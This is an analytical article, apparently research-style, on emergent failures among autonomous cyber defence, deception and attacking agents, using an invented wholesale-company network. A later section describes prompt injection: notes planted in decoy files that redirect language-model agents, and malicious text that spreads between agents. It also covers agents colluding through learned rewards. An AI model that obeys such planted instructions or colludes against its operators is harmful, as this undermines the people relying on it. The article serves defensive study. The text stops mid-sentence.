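# Emergent behaviour among many cyber defence and deception agents, and how to test for it before deployment

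## The agents, the networks they share and what counts as emergent behaviour

A defence agent is software that observes a computer network and chooses protective actions, such as disconnecting a machine, without a person approving each one. Organisations often buy these agents one at a time from different suppliers, so a network can have several that nobody designed to work together. Attackers use attacking agents, which plan and carry out intrusions and adjust to what they find. All the agents that act on connected networks, whoever built or owns them, make up a defence ecosystem. Together, they may do something that none of them would do alone, which is called emergent behaviour. An organisation would want to find such behaviour before the agents have control of machines that people depend on.

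Defenders are under pressure to let software act on attacks, as well as raise alarms, because people can be slow to respond. Lohn, Knack and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Cyber Defence*, give the example of HermeticWiper, malware that Russia launched on the eve of its 2022 invasion of Ukraine and that deletes the software a computer needs to start. Engineers had analysed the code and published ways to recognise it within hours, but it was still disabling Ukrainian computers at least a month later. Lohn, Knack and colleagues also found that most work on AI for defence had gone into detecting attacks and little into acting on them. The gap between detection and action remains, as Florian Roth of the security firm Nextron Systems observes in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026): an alert may come within seconds, while people can still need an hour to decide to switch off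 a live system.

### An example network

An invented wholesale company has 400 user machines and 30 servers. One server checks every login, one holds the order database, one faces the internet and one keeps the backups. Six agents act on this network, and the company owns five of them.

| Agent | What it observes | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Isolating agent | Alerts from each machine, traffic between machines | Cut a machine off from the network, or reconnect it |
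| Restoring agent | The list of isolated machines, their files and running programs | Wipe a machine and reinstall it from a stored image |
| Patching agent | Software versions on every machine, newly published weaknesses | Install updates and restart machines |
| Deception agent | The network's layout, any contact with its decoys | Create, move and alter decoys |
| Friendly red agent | Whatever an intruder could find: open services, error messages, stray passwords | Try to break in, within set limits, and report how |
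| Outside attacking agent | The same, at first only from the internet | Break in, move between machines, steal or encrypt data |

The fifth agent's name comes from security staff's habit of calling attackers red and defenders blue. None of the six agents has a full view of the network or receives the others' reasons for acting. They affect each other mostly through changes to the machines. For example, when the isolating agent cuts off a server, the patching agent can no longer find it.

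The friendly red agent and the outside attacking agent could be the same program. ARTEX, Cairn and similar packages, which security agencies call agentic offensive frameworks, began as lawful tools for testing a network by attacking it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. Criminals then adopted them. The intelligence firm Infrawatch has tracked 10,848 services running such frameworks on 8,105 hosts, presumably including some run by lawful testers. Attackers have used the frameworks in real intrusions, and by November 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had responded to numerous incidents at federal, state and local bodies and in critical infrastructure, Help Net Security reports. On the wholesaler's network, an authorised test and a real intrusion can therefore produce nearly the same traffic.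 Someone has to tell the isolating agent which source to ignore, and an attacker who learns of that exemption can use it to avoid being isolated.

### Three ways to make a policy

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it observes. The wholesaler's isolating agent could get its policy in three ways.

A person writes the rules in a playbook, such as a rule to isolate a user machine when a given alert appears on it. The response is fixed, and anyone can read the rule.

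Reinforcement learning produces the rule by trial and error against a numerical reward. The designers might deduct one point for each hour a member of staff cannot work and fifty for each server the attacker controls. The agent then goes through many thousands of practice intrusions, and the training procedure shifts its policy towards actions that lose fewer points. The deduction for lost work matters because every response has a downside, whether or not the machine was compromised, as Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) point out in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*. They also note that nobody can train an agent against live intrusions on a working network. Training therefore takes place mostly in a simulator, a program that models a network abstractly, without real machines or software. There the agent meets only the other agents that the simulator's makers included, which may not resemble the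 ones it will meet at the wholesaler's. Cross-play tests how an agent handles unfamiliar agents by running it alongside ones it was not designed or trained to work with.

A language-model agent uses a large language model to make decisions and call software tools. Li and Zhu (2025), in *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience*, describe its usual parts as the model, a lasting memory, a set of tools and a person who can step in. Suppose an alert comes from a machine in the accounts department. The agent reads it and calls a tool that lists the machine's recent outgoing traffic. It also retrieves from memory an odd login three weeks earlier, which makes a slow intrusion more likely. A simple playbook would have fixed the response in advance, but this agent has to choose one. Isolating the machine at once limits the damage but may alert the intruder, while letting the intruder continue in a controlled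 setting would reveal more about their aim. Li and Zhu would have the agent handle routine cases alone and pass ambiguous or high-impact ones to a person. They describe how to build such an agent but do not measure how often it would choose well.

### Decoys

A decoy is a fake host, service, file or credential with no legitimate use. A fake host or service is also called a honeypot. No employee has a reason to open a fake payroll server, for example, so any contact with it is suspicious. A deception agent is a defence agent that creates, places or changes decoys to mislead attackers.

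Some made-up numbers show how much that is worth. Let one machine in a thousand hold an intruder on a given day. An ordinary detector catches 90% of intruders and wrongly flags 1% of clean machines. Of the machines it flags, only

0.001 × 0.9 / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 8%

really hold an intruder. Now take a decoy that only 30% of intruders touch, but that a clean machine touches one day in 100,000. The same sum gives about 97%. The decoy misses most intruders, yet its alarms are nearly always right, and an agent that acts without asking anyone needs alarms of that quality.

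The calculation assumes that clean machines leave the decoy alone, but that assumption is no longer safe in a network full of agents. The patching agent scans for outdated software every night and will find the fake payroll server, which the deception agent has made to look badly out of date. The friendly red agent will find it too. The company can give both agents a list of decoys, but an attacker could then steal the list.

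The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) still recommends using decoys against attackers. In November 2026 it advised organisations to place them where no legitimate user would go, to give early warning and use up an attacking agent's time and limited number of attempts, Infosecurity Magazine reports. Ireland's NCSC expects current attack frameworks to trigger decoys because the frameworks favour speed over stealth. That is a forecast about today's tools, but experiments have also tested how attacking agents respond to decoys.

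### What counts as emergent behaviour

One night the wholesaler's patching agent updates the order database server and restarts it. The server sends no traffic for a few minutes, and then every machine that uses it reconnects at once. The isolating agent's policy treats a gap in traffic followed by a burst as a sign of intrusion, so it isolates the server. The restoring agent wipes the isolated server and reinstalls last week's image, which lacks the update. The isolating agent reconnects the clean server, the patching agent finds it unpatched, and the cycle starts again.

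Every agent here followed its policy. If any one of them runs alone, the database comes back within minutes. Emergent behaviour means a pattern like this, which appears in the joint behaviour of several agents but not when each is examined alone.

A fault in a single agent differs from emergent behaviour because it continues when the other agents are removed. For example, if the isolating agent cuts off every machine whose clock is wrong, it will still do so after the company removes the other five agents.

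Intended teamwork is harder to separate from emergent behaviour. When the isolating agent cuts off an infected laptop and the restoring agent then cleans it, that sequence also needs both agents, so it fits the definition so far. But somebody specified the hand-over, so the definition must also require that nobody designed the pattern. This condition is less clear for agents trained as a team by reinforcement learning, because their designers reward a result and leave the means open. If two such agents come to divide the network between them, it seems reasonable to call the division emergent, since nobody chose it, and also to welcome it, since emergent behaviour need not be harmful.

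Surprise is a poor test of whether behaviour is emergent. An operator who never read the restoring agent's manual will be surprised when it wipes a laptop, even though it is designed to do that. The database cycle would still be emergent even if an engineer had predicted it on paper.

The phrase "examined alone" is difficult to apply, because whether a behaviour counts as emergent depends partly on how thorough the single-agent tests were. If the testers had played the isolating agent a recording of a server restart, they would have seen its part in the cycle without any other agent present. Correlated failure, in which many agents make the same mistake at once because they share a model, data or configuration, is a borderline case. If the isolating and restoring agents both read the same outdated list of machines, a good test of either would expose the error, but neither test would show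 that both agents fail at the same time and so can't serve as checks on each other.

### What is in use

The agents in the example are ahead of documented practice, though by less than it may seem. Lohn and colleagues found in June 2023 that no autonomous cyber defence system had reached operational use. Playbooks, however, already isolate or reinstall machines in production with no person in the loop, according to a November 2026 paper by Rice and colleagues. The three academics also write that they know of no defender in production whose response policy came from reinforcement learning, and that surveys place such defenders at the research stage. They may not know of every system in use, and suppliers have little reason to publish how their products choose responses. Still, the researchers' account fits what the NCSC wrote that month, as reported by Infosecurity Magazine, that agentic defence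 will in time be the best answer to attacking agents but the programmes need time to mature.

A company today could thus plausibly run playbook versions of the isolating, restoring and patching agents and face real attacking agents. That would be enough to produce the database cycle, which doesn't require any agent to learn. Hardly anyone has been able to observe a large mixed population of agents at work. Evidence about one therefore has to come from theory, simulators, emulated networks (test networks of real operating systems and services on virtual machines, also called cyber ranges), or groups of agents doing some other job.

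### The Cyber Shield

Britain has the most developed public plan for such a population. Ministers announced a national "cyber shield" in April 2026, and in May GCHQ's director said it should be running within five years, according to Computer Weekly's *National cyber shield could be ready in five years*. On 7 July the NCSC published a blueprint in which red agents would look for weaknesses and blue agents would defend against threats in real time. The agents would operate across critical infrastructure, under the control of the organisations that own the systems.

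Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* lists the six functions the NCSC considers necessary:

- AI reliable and explainable enough to make significant changes to live systems
- federated agents, which can run national operations or answer to a single organisation, with secure means of cooperating
- automated discovery and mitigation of vulnerabilities
- sharing of insight between organisations, so that agents can contain threats others have found
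- automated scanning of critical UK address ranges
- automated national mitigation, such as blocking a malicious domain everywhere

The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* reports that national scanning exists in some form but fully autonomous fixing does not, and that the July blueprint gave no timeline. By November the project had become a five-year programme in which the NCSC supplies the core platform and data and industry builds the defensive tools, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*.

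If the wholesaler joined, its isolating agent would act partly on reports from agents at other companies. The purpose of the scheme is to let a warning from one victim protect thousands. But a single wrong report or wrongly blocked domain could also cause the same outage at all of them, and using tools from a few suppliers on a common platform would make correlated failure more likely. None of the six functions is a test of how the agents behave together, although the demand for reliability could be read as including such a test.

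Most published doubts about the Shield concern matters other than joint behaviour. Michael Adjej of the security firm Illumio told Computer Weekly that old infrastructure and slow patching would keep defence from running at machine speed, that cost could exclude public bodies, and that without sound identity and data management the Shield might amplify existing weaknesses. Kevin Marriott of Immersive asked who would act on the findings of a national scanner. Michael Jepson of CybaVerse argued that organisations get breached through weak passwords and misconfiguration, often failures of process that an agent would not flag. These critics work for companies that sell security products and services, but their objections are specific, and the NCSC concedes "significant delivery challenges". Rik Ferguson of Forescout comes closest to discussing joint behaviour. In Professional Security's *Cyber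 Shield comments*, he says that a wrong defensive action in a hospital or industrial plant can disrupt as much as the attack would, so automated responses need strong safeguards and somebody accountable for them.

### Why defenders cannot copy attackers

In September 2026 Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, gave a more basic reason for caution. NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* starts from security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that offensive problems are technical and defensive problems are political. Attackers ask whether an exploit works and how to avoid detection, but defenders must also show, before changing anything, that the change will not harm the business. According to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, the argument's "inconvenient truth" is that AI-enabled attacks will grow while agentic defence may struggle to keep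 up, and that copying attackers' methods would risk breaking things.

Chismon's remedy is to estimate how risky each defensive action is and automate the least risky first, which often means advising a person and leaving the system alone. He adds that nobody yet knows how to prove that a "low risk" action is low risk. He lists as research questions whether AI could show from traffic logs that an organisation knows every route by which clients connect, and whether it could take a program apart and identify every network call the program could ever make.

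Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs disputes half of this in Global Security Mag's *"AI set to help cyber attackers more than defenders", UK official warns*, arguing that attackers have constraints too. An agent that scans the wrong target or leaves evidence can get its operator arrested, whereas an engineer whose firewall change breaks remote access faces an outage review. Krell's remedy is similar to Chismon's. He would have organisations approve classes of low-risk, reversible actions in advance, with tested ways to undo them, and keep a person in charge of the rest.

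Both proposals judge actions one at a time, so they can miss how one agent's action affects another. An action that looks reversible, such as isolating a machine, may not be if another agent needs that machine. If the wholesaler's isolating agent cuts off the login server, the restoring agent may be unable to log in anywhere to undo the isolation. The NCSC's general guidance on agents from May 2026 has a similar gap. It recommends tightly bounded pilots and holds that an agent is not ready if nobody can "understand, monitor or contain" its actions, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. Each of the wholesaler's five agents could pass that test and the database cycle could still occur. In shadow running, an agent makes decisions on live data and its operators record its actions without carrying them out. This would probably also miss the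 cycle if all five agents ran that way, because the patching agent would never restart the server and the isolating agent would have nothing to react to.

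## Theory: how agents that work alone can fail together

In the database cycle, three agents each follow a sensible policy and together keep a server offline. Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, offer a formal way to describe such cases. Take a specification F, a condition that behaviour either meets or breaks. Write π₁ to π_N for the policies of N agents and π for their joint policy. The group has an emergent property when

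F(π) ≠ F(π₁) ∧ … ∧ F(π_N)

where ∧ stands for "and". The worrying case is the one in which every agent meets F alone and the group breaks it.

Altmann and colleagues say the problem arises mainly when designers split a goal for the whole system into goals for single agents. The wholesaler wants to keep trading and keep intruders out. That is too vague to build into one product, so the patching agent's goal is to leave no outdated software, and the isolating agent's goal is to leave no suspicious machine connected. Both agents can meet their goals even if the wholesaler's orders stop.

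The researchers show the effect with pairs of agents that move around a grid. Each agent plans its route alone, much as products from different suppliers would. In one layout, both agents must pass through a single door from opposite sides. They reach it at the same moment and block each other permanently. In another, one agent trails behind the other and reaches every coin just after the other has taken it. The researchers designed the layouts to produce these failures, so the results show that they can happen but not how often.

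*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures by what the agents are trying to achieve. In miscoordination, agents share an objective but still fail to cooperate. In conflict, agents have different objectives and reach an outcome that could be better for one of them without being worse for any other. In collusion, agents cooperate in ways people do not want, as when competing shops keep prices high.

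The six mechanisms below are constructed examples set on the wholesaler's network, with invented numbers. Most of the relevant published evidence comes from agents doing other jobs.

### Agents that undo each other's work

The deception agent runs 50 decoys, each with a planted weakness such as an old web server with a well-known flaw. The patching agent finds the flaw and installs the update. The deception agent then finds that the decoy no longer looks inviting, so it restores the old version.

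With one scan a night, this wastes 50 repairs a day and might go unnoticed. Suppose the company, worried about the speed of attacks, has both agents check every ten minutes. Each decoy is then repaired and replanted 144 times a day, which adds up to 7,200 pointless repairs and as many replantings across the 50 decoys. In the patching agent's weekly report, these repairs would look like excellent performance.

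The loop also makes the decoys less effective. Every repair sets off a false alarm, and a server whose software version switches back and forth every ten minutes is easy to recognise as fake. *WiP* (Landsborough, Rowe and colleagues, 2024), a work-in-progress paper on combining several kinds of decoy, lists highly predictable changes among the signs that gave one honeypot away.

The loop is a conflict by Hammond and colleagues' definitions, although it looks like miscoordination because one company owns both agents and wants one thing. One agent's goal depends on the number of outdated machines, and the other's on the number of inviting decoys. Someone therefore has to change the patching agent's goal, because telling that agent which servers are decoys will not help if its goal still counts them as outdated machines.

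Miscoordination in the strict sense requires agents that share a goal but follow different conventions. For example, the isolating agent's supplier might regard an isolated machine as evidence to preserve, while the restoring agent's supplier regards it as ready to wipe. Hammond and colleagues tested such a clash with two language models that had to make way for emergency vehicles. They trained one on the American rule of pulling over to the right and the other on an Indian rule of pulling over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 scenarios, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. The result shows that competent agents can fail this badly because they differ on one convention. It is weak evidence of how often suppliers' conventions will clash, because the researchers chose opposite rules and used models that are now old.

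Practice against attackers does not prepare an agent to work with teammates. When two sides compete and one's gain is the other's loss, a designer can find a strategy that guarantees at least a certain result whatever the opponent does. There is no such guarantee with teammates, because they may have settled on any of many workable conventions.

### Chains of isolation

Suppose the isolating agent cuts off a file server by mistake. The machines that use it retry their connections and then look for other servers. This produces a burst of failed connections to many addresses, which looks like an intruder scanning the network. The agent then isolates one of those machines, and the machines that depend on it start retrying too.

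Let r be the average number of further isolations that each isolation directly causes. The first causes r more, those cause r² between them, and so on. The expected total is

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r), if r is below 1.

With r = 0.6, the total is 2.5. A supplier testing the agent would see short chains that stop by themselves and might reasonably accept them.

Now the company adds a second isolating agent from another supplier, which watches logins instead of traffic. A machine that has lost a server also fails to log in to it, so this agent may isolate the machine too. Suppose that when the second agent runs alone, r is again 0.6 and the expected total is again 2.5. When both agents run, each isolation, whichever agent made it, sets off an average of 0.6 more through traffic and 0.6 more through logins, so r rises to 1.2 even though neither supplier has changed its agent. The expected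 numbers of isolations in successive rounds are then 1, 1.2, 1.44 and 1.73, and the total grows without limit.

Not every chain runs away when r is above 1, because the first isolation may happen to cause no others. Let q be the probability that a chain dies out. It dies out only if every branch that the first isolation starts also dies out. If the number of follow-on isolations has a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for counts of independent, individually unlikely events, then

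q = e^(−r(1 − q)).

For r = 1.2, the solution below 1 is about 0.69, so 69% of chains die out and 31% run away. The chains that die out contain 5.7 isolations on average, which operators could mistake for ordinary trouble. Three trial runs would have about a one-in-three chance of showing no runaway chain.

These results depend on several assumptions:

- **The reactions add.** Each agent must respond to the other's isolations as strongly as to its own. If it causes 0.6 more after its own and only 0.3 after the other's, r is 0.9 and the expected total is 10. If an isolation by one agent makes the other more sensitive, r could exceed 1.2.
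- **The agents choose different machines.** If a third of each agent's choices coincide with the other's, r falls to 1.0, and with any more overlap every chain eventually dies out.
- **The network is large.** An isolated machine can't be isolated again, so a spreading chain slows down. If follow-ons fall at random across the wholesaler's 430 machines, a runaway chain would stop at roughly 31% of them, or about 135. That is a rough figure for so small a network, but it would still be a serious outage.
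- **Machines are much alike.** In fact nothing depends on most laptops, and almost everything depends on the login server.

Random tests can miss runaway chains when a few machines cause most of the isolations. Suppose one machine in 50 is heavily used and causes 60 further isolations, while the rest cause none. The average is still 1.2, but in a large network fewer than 1% of chains that start at a random machine run away, so a hundred random trials would have about an even chance of missing the problem. If the chain starts at one of the heavily used machines, the probability of a runaway is 32%.

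*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) calls this pattern unstable emergence. The term comes from a classification by the computer scientist Jochen Fromm, in which a system becomes unstable when its feedback only reinforces or only inhibits. The paper's example is a nuclear chain reaction, where r would be the number of further fissions that each fission causes. The patch-and-replant loop repeats without end but stays the same size, whereas a chain of isolations can grow and so needs some opposing feedback, such as a limit on isolations per hour.

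### Correlated failure

The restoring agent could check the isolating agent's work by inspecting each isolated machine and refusing to wipe any it finds healthy. Suppose each agent mistakes one healthy machine in 100 for a compromised one. If their errors are independent, both agents will be wrong about one healthy machine in 10,000. If half of each agent's errors come from a shared source, such as a supplier's list of known malware, both will be wrong about roughly one in 200, which is fifty times as many. Each agent's own error rate is 1% in either case, so testing them separately would not reveal the difference.

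Sharing also means that an error can affect many machines at once. Independent mistakes at a rate of 1% would affect about four of the 400 user machines at a time. A faulty malware entry that matches the company's accounting program would affect all 400 at once, even if the average error rate over the year were the same.

Suppliers have a strong reason to accept the risk of correlated failure that comes with building many agents on one model. As Hammond and colleagues point out, software is easy to copy, so a developer can spread the high cost of training one model over millions of instances. Buying agents built on different models would reduce correlated failure, but a company can't simply maximise variety. Hammond and colleagues also suggest that systems derived from the same model may predict one another more easily, so a more varied set of agents could be more prone to clashes between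 their conventions.

Agents can also repeat each other's mistakes even when they don't share a model. Darius and colleagues describe a risk of "strong coupling", in which agents trust and act on what other agents do. For example, an agent at another company might wrongly report a parcel carrier's address as malicious through a national warning service like the planned Cyber Shield. The wholesaler's agent then blocks the address and reports the block, so a third company's agent sees two reports. Once 40 companies have blocked the carrier, the service holds 40 reports based on one observation.

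Darius and colleagues describe a similar sequence in an invented welfare system. One agency's agent labels an applicant high-risk, and the label passes to other agencies, whose agents come to treat it as established. They extrapolated the scenario from real automated welfare systems, including some that courts and inquiries condemned, but nobody has observed the full sequence among agents.

Information can also degrade as language models pass it on. Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, describes an experiment by Hammond's group in which GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles. At first it could answer about 96% of factual questions from the text, but after eight rewrites, fewer than 60%. The prompts asked for style changes, such as a humorous version, and newer models would probably lose less. Still, an incident summary that passes through several agents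 could lose the detail that showed the alert was false.

### Decoys that mislead friendly agents

Deception works partly because, as Landsborough and colleagues note, computers usually give accurate information about themselves. A company's own agents depend on that accuracy too. If the deception agent leaves a false map of the network in a shared folder, the friendly red agent may spend its allotted time attacking machines that don't exist.

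The opposite trick, giving real machines the signs of a honeypot, could be more harmful. Landsborough and colleagues plan to do this because careful attackers avoid machines that look like honeypots. Suppose the deception agent disguises the wholesaler's order database this way. The friendly red agent has instructions to skip decoys, so it leaves one of the company's most valuable servers untested. If the isolating agent recognises decoys by the same signs, it treats every clerk who opens an order as touching a decoy and starts isolating the clerks' machines.

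Agents could not rely on public tools to spot honeypots. Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, rates how likely a device is to be a honeypot. In a study that Landsborough and colleagues cite, about 70% of the industrial systems that it marked as honeypots really were. An agent that skipped every marked system would also have skipped the other 30% or so, which were real equipment. A private list of decoys is more accurate, but only while every agent has the current version, and the deception agent keeps moving the decoys.

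Language-model agents add a further problem because they receive both their instructions and the material they work on as text, so a sentence in a file can act as an instruction. Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, planting text that redirects someone else's agent. A deception agent could use the same technique in defence, leaving a note in a fake file that says the machine belongs to a hospital and all work on it must stop, in the hope that an attacking agent will obey. But if the company's restoring agent also runs on a language model and inspects that file, it may obey too.

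Friendly agents would see such notes far more often than attackers would. A friendly agent that inspects 50 decoys every night reads the notes 18,250 times a year, while an intruder might read three of them. Even if the friendly agent obeys only one time in 1,000, it will wrongly stop work about 18 times a year.

Planted instructions can also spread from one agent to another. Schroeder de Witt describes work by Lee and Tiwari in which compromised agents automatically forwarded malicious text to others. He also reports that Peigné and colleagues tested a defence on seven language-model agents in a simulated chemical laboratory, giving them a false memory of having safely refused a malicious prompt. The share of runs without an explosion rose from 76.7% to 83.3%, and to 90% when the false memory also included warning the other agents. The agents accepted unusual but harmless requests about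 as often as before.

This suggests that a company could protect its agents without making them much less useful. However, an attacker could presumably give an attacking agent the same kind of memory, and the planted notes would lose much of their value. Landsborough and colleagues designed their deceptions with attackers in mind, so we can only guess how often the deceptions would mislead friendly agents.

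### Attackers who provoke the defence

An intruder controls one laptop in the wholesaler's accounts department and wants to stop the company trading. The intruder cannot break into the login server, which is fully patched, so they use the laptop to send traffic to a decoy and forge the login server's address as the sender. The isolating agent trusts alarms from decoys, so it cuts off the login server, and staff can no longer log in.

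The attacker needs only some knowledge of the isolating agent's policy, even if the login server has no weakness. The attack uses the decoys' main strength against the company. The earlier figure of 97% for decoy alarms was based on the assumption that contact with a decoy was hard to fake.

Attackers can also look for the worst place to start a chain, and try again if it fails. In the network of unequal machines, an accident would usually start in a harmless place, since a chain from a random machine ran away less than 1% of the time. A chain from a heavily used machine ran away 32% of the time. Attackers can exploit even a limit on isolations. If the company allows 20 an hour, the intruder can provoke 20 false ones and then move freely until the hour is up.

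Darius and colleagues describe a comparable danger in electricity grids, where false measurements can lead a control centre to take the wrong action and start a chain of failures. Schroeder de Witt adds that weak authentication lets attackers stage false-flag operations, in which an attack appears to come from somebody else. Stronger authentication would stop the forged message to the decoy, but it would not help if the intruder took over a real server and made it misbehave.

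A slower kind of provocation works on agents that keep learning after installation. An intruder might stage harmless alarms from one part of the network for weeks, until the isolating agent learns that it only loses points by isolating machines there. Schroeder de Witt describes model-free opponent shaping, a method that trains one agent to steer another agent's learning without access to how that agent learns. It was tested on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate. Against other learning agents, it scored higher than steady cooperation would have. A computer network is far more complicated than that game, and an intruder would have fewer chances to practise unseen. An agent that follows a fixed playbook is immune to this attack but still vulnerable to the forged message.

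Attacking and defending agents could also provoke each other. In a scenario from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), one state's attacking agents learn that aggression gets them further into a network, and another state's defence agents learn that hitting back protects their network better. Each side's learning then gives the other a reason to escalate. The wholesaler's agents could not join such a spiral because they can act only on its own network, but agents allowed to disrupt an attacker's machines could.

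### Coordination that nobody planned

Suppose the friendly red agent earns a point for every break-in it reports, the deception agent earns one for every contact with a decoy, and both keep learning. The red agent breaks into a decoy easily, and both agents earn a point. The deception agent then places more decoys where the red agent has been looking, which makes the next break-ins easier. After some months both scores are high, but the red agent has almost stopped testing real servers.

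The two agents have exchanged no messages, so reading their communications would not reveal the arrangement. Each has learned which actions are rewarded, given what the other does. This is collusion under Hammond and colleagues' definition, which does not require intention and covers agents whose interests fit together in a way that their owners would not want.

The best real evidence for such a process comes from German petrol stations, which began to adopt pricing software widely in 2017. Where two stations competed and both had adopted it, profit margins rose by 28%, according to research cited by Hammond and colleagues. Darius and colleagues explain how this can happen without an agreement. One program tries a higher price, its competitor's program learns that matching it earns more than undercutting it, and the first program then keeps the higher price. This evidence applies less well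 to defence agents, because two petrol stations both profit from high prices, whereas the red agent and the deception agent share an interest only because the company chose poor scores. If the company gave no points for breaking into decoys, the incentive would disappear.

Competition can also produce tactics that nobody foresaw. Schroeder de Witt cites OpenAI's hide-and-seek game, in which simple rewards led agents to shelter behind boxes and use ramps in ways no one had taught them. He compares such tactics to insider threats, since they can undermine a system without an outside attacker. The comparison seems too gloomy as a general rule, because emergent behaviour can also be useful.

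### Where the mechanisms fit in the published classifications

The table sorts the constructed examples by Hammond and colleagues' three types of failure. It also shows which mechanisms need an attacker and which need agents that keep learning after deployment.

| Mechanism | Type of failure | Needs an attacker? | Needs continued learning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undoing each other's work | Conflict, or miscoordination if the goals match | No | No |
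| Chains of isolation | Miscoordination | No | No |
| Correlated failure | Outside the three types | No | No |
| Decoys misleading friendly agents | Mostly miscoordination | No | No |
| Provoked defenders | Outside the three types | Yes | Only in the slow form |
| Unplanned coordination | Collusion, if harmful | No | Usually |

Correlated failure and provocation fall outside the three types because they depend less on the agents' goals than on what the agents share or how others can exploit them. Hammond and colleagues cover such cases in a separate list of seven risk factors. Correlated failure belongs under network effects, and provocation under security. The risk factors may be more useful to testers than the types, because testers can look for a shared malware list before anything has gone wrong.

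Schroeder de Witt's survey, which is organised by threat, lists cascades separately from harmful behaviour that arises without an attacker. The chain of isolations shows how easily one becomes the other, since it begins by accident but an intruder who has seen it happen can trigger it deliberately. He also lists cyber defence systems that coordinate their responses as one of the places where agents already interact. There is little sign of learned defenders in production, so these systems may well be playbooks, which are enough to produce most of the mechanisms described here.

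Darius and colleagues identify 17 risks in seven categories, partly from published experiments and partly from their invented electricity and welfare systems. Their method can show that a sequence of events is plausible but does not estimate how likely it is. Two categories concern the stage of a system's life at which a risk arises, which the other classifications treat less directly. "Start-up risks" arise when the system keeps repeating early information or decisions that may be wrong, as with the welfare applicant labelled high-risk. "Limit risks" appear only after agents have interacted long enough to settle into a harmful pattern, as the red agent and the deception agent did, so a one-week trial could miss them. Another category, "exit risks", covers agents that leave a system and so weaken it. If the wholesaler's staff lose patience after a third false outage and switch off the isolating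 agent, the restoring agent will wait indefinitely for a list of isolated machines.

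## Theory: why the joint behaviour is hard to predict

An engineer with the manuals for the patching, isolating and restoring agents could work out the database cycle in an afternoon. Predicting what all six agents will do on the wholesaler's network over the next year is much harder. Some of the difficulty would remain even if every agent followed fixed rules and nobody meant any harm. The rest arises because the agents respond to each other, learn and face attackers.

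### Outcomes that only a simulation can reveal

Knowing every rule in a system may not be enough to predict its behaviour. In *Weak Emergence*, Bedau (1997) considers a system of many parts and a rule for how they change from one moment to the next. He calls a large-scale state of the system weakly emergent if it follows from the rule, the starting conditions and any outside events, but can be derived only by simulation. This means applying the rule one step at a time until the state appears.

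His main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive, and a living cell survives if two or three were. The R pentomino, a starting pattern of five living cells, grows wildly and throws off debris. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find out whether it grows forever is to run it. It settles down after 1,103 steps, in a region of 51 by 109 cells. There can be no general shortcut, because the mathematician John Conway proved that Life patterns can form a working computer, and no algorithm can tell, for every possible computer program, whether it will ever stop.

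The wholesaler's agents follow more complicated rules than the cells in the Game of Life, so there is little reason to expect their behaviour to be easier to predict. More generally, Altmann and colleagues argue that designers can simulate the result of agents' joint actions but cannot work backwards from a group goal to the right action for each agent.

Weak emergence in Bedau's sense is narrower than emergent behaviour as defined for the wholesaler. The database cycle is emergent but not weakly emergent, because an engineer can derive it on paper. Altmann and colleagues instead follow Fromm's classification, where weak emergence means simple feedback that is predictable in principle. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports that some philosophers object to Bedau's definition because it describes only the limits of our knowledge. That dispute matters little to a tester, who has to run the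 system whether a shortcut for predicting its behaviour doesn't exist or just isn't known.

The argument concerns exact histories, however, and companies can often manage with less detail. Bedau points out that weakly emergent states can obey simple statistical laws. In Life, most random starting patterns soon produce a glider, a small shape that travels across the grid, and running many patterns shows how often this happens. He also describes a simulated population of food-seeking agents that inherited their own mutation rates. Natural selection lowered the rates to roughly between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. When the researchers scrambled every agent's inherited behaviour, the rates rose, as they had predicted, and later fell back. They could predict that the average would rise even though they could not have derived any one agent's fate without running the model.

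Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, give this reply a more formal basis. They studied one-dimensional cellular automata similar to Life and looked for simpler rules that reproduce the large-scale behaviour while ignoring small details. They found such rules even for some systems whose exact course can only be found by simulating every step. *Prediction* (2010) compares this to a gas, whose pressure can be calculated from its volume, temperature and quantity even though nobody can track its molecules.

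Similarly, we can use the spreading rate in the chain of isolations to predict whether chains can keep growing, but not which machines they will reach. We need even less knowledge to use a fixed limit. If a single gateway has to approve every isolation and allows 20 an hour, at most 160 machines can go offline in an eight-hour day, whatever the agents do. (If two isolating agents each keep their own count, the figure is 320.) But we can't use either the rate or the limit to predict whether the login server will be one of those machines, which may be what the company most needs to know.

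### More than one stable outcome

Suppose two defence agents from different suppliers detect an intruder on the same laptop. Each can isolate the laptop or keep observing. If only one isolates it, that agent loses 1 point for the interruption and the other loses nothing. If both isolate it, they interfere with each other and each loses 4. If neither does, the intruder spreads and each loses 10. The table gives the first agent's loss and then the second's.

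| | Second agent isolates | Second agent observes |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent isolates** | 4, 4 | 1, 0 |
| **First agent observes** | 0, 1 | 10, 10 |

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no agent can do better by changing its own choice alone. This game has two equilibria without any randomness: the first agent isolates and the second observes, or the reverse. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which both choose at random. Let p be the probability that the second agent isolates. The first agent then expects to lose 4p + (1 − p) = 1 + 3p if it isolates and 10(1 − p) if it observes. It is indifferent when these are equal, which gives p = 9/13, or about 69%. The same holds for the second agent. The probability that they make the same choice, and so miscoordinate, is

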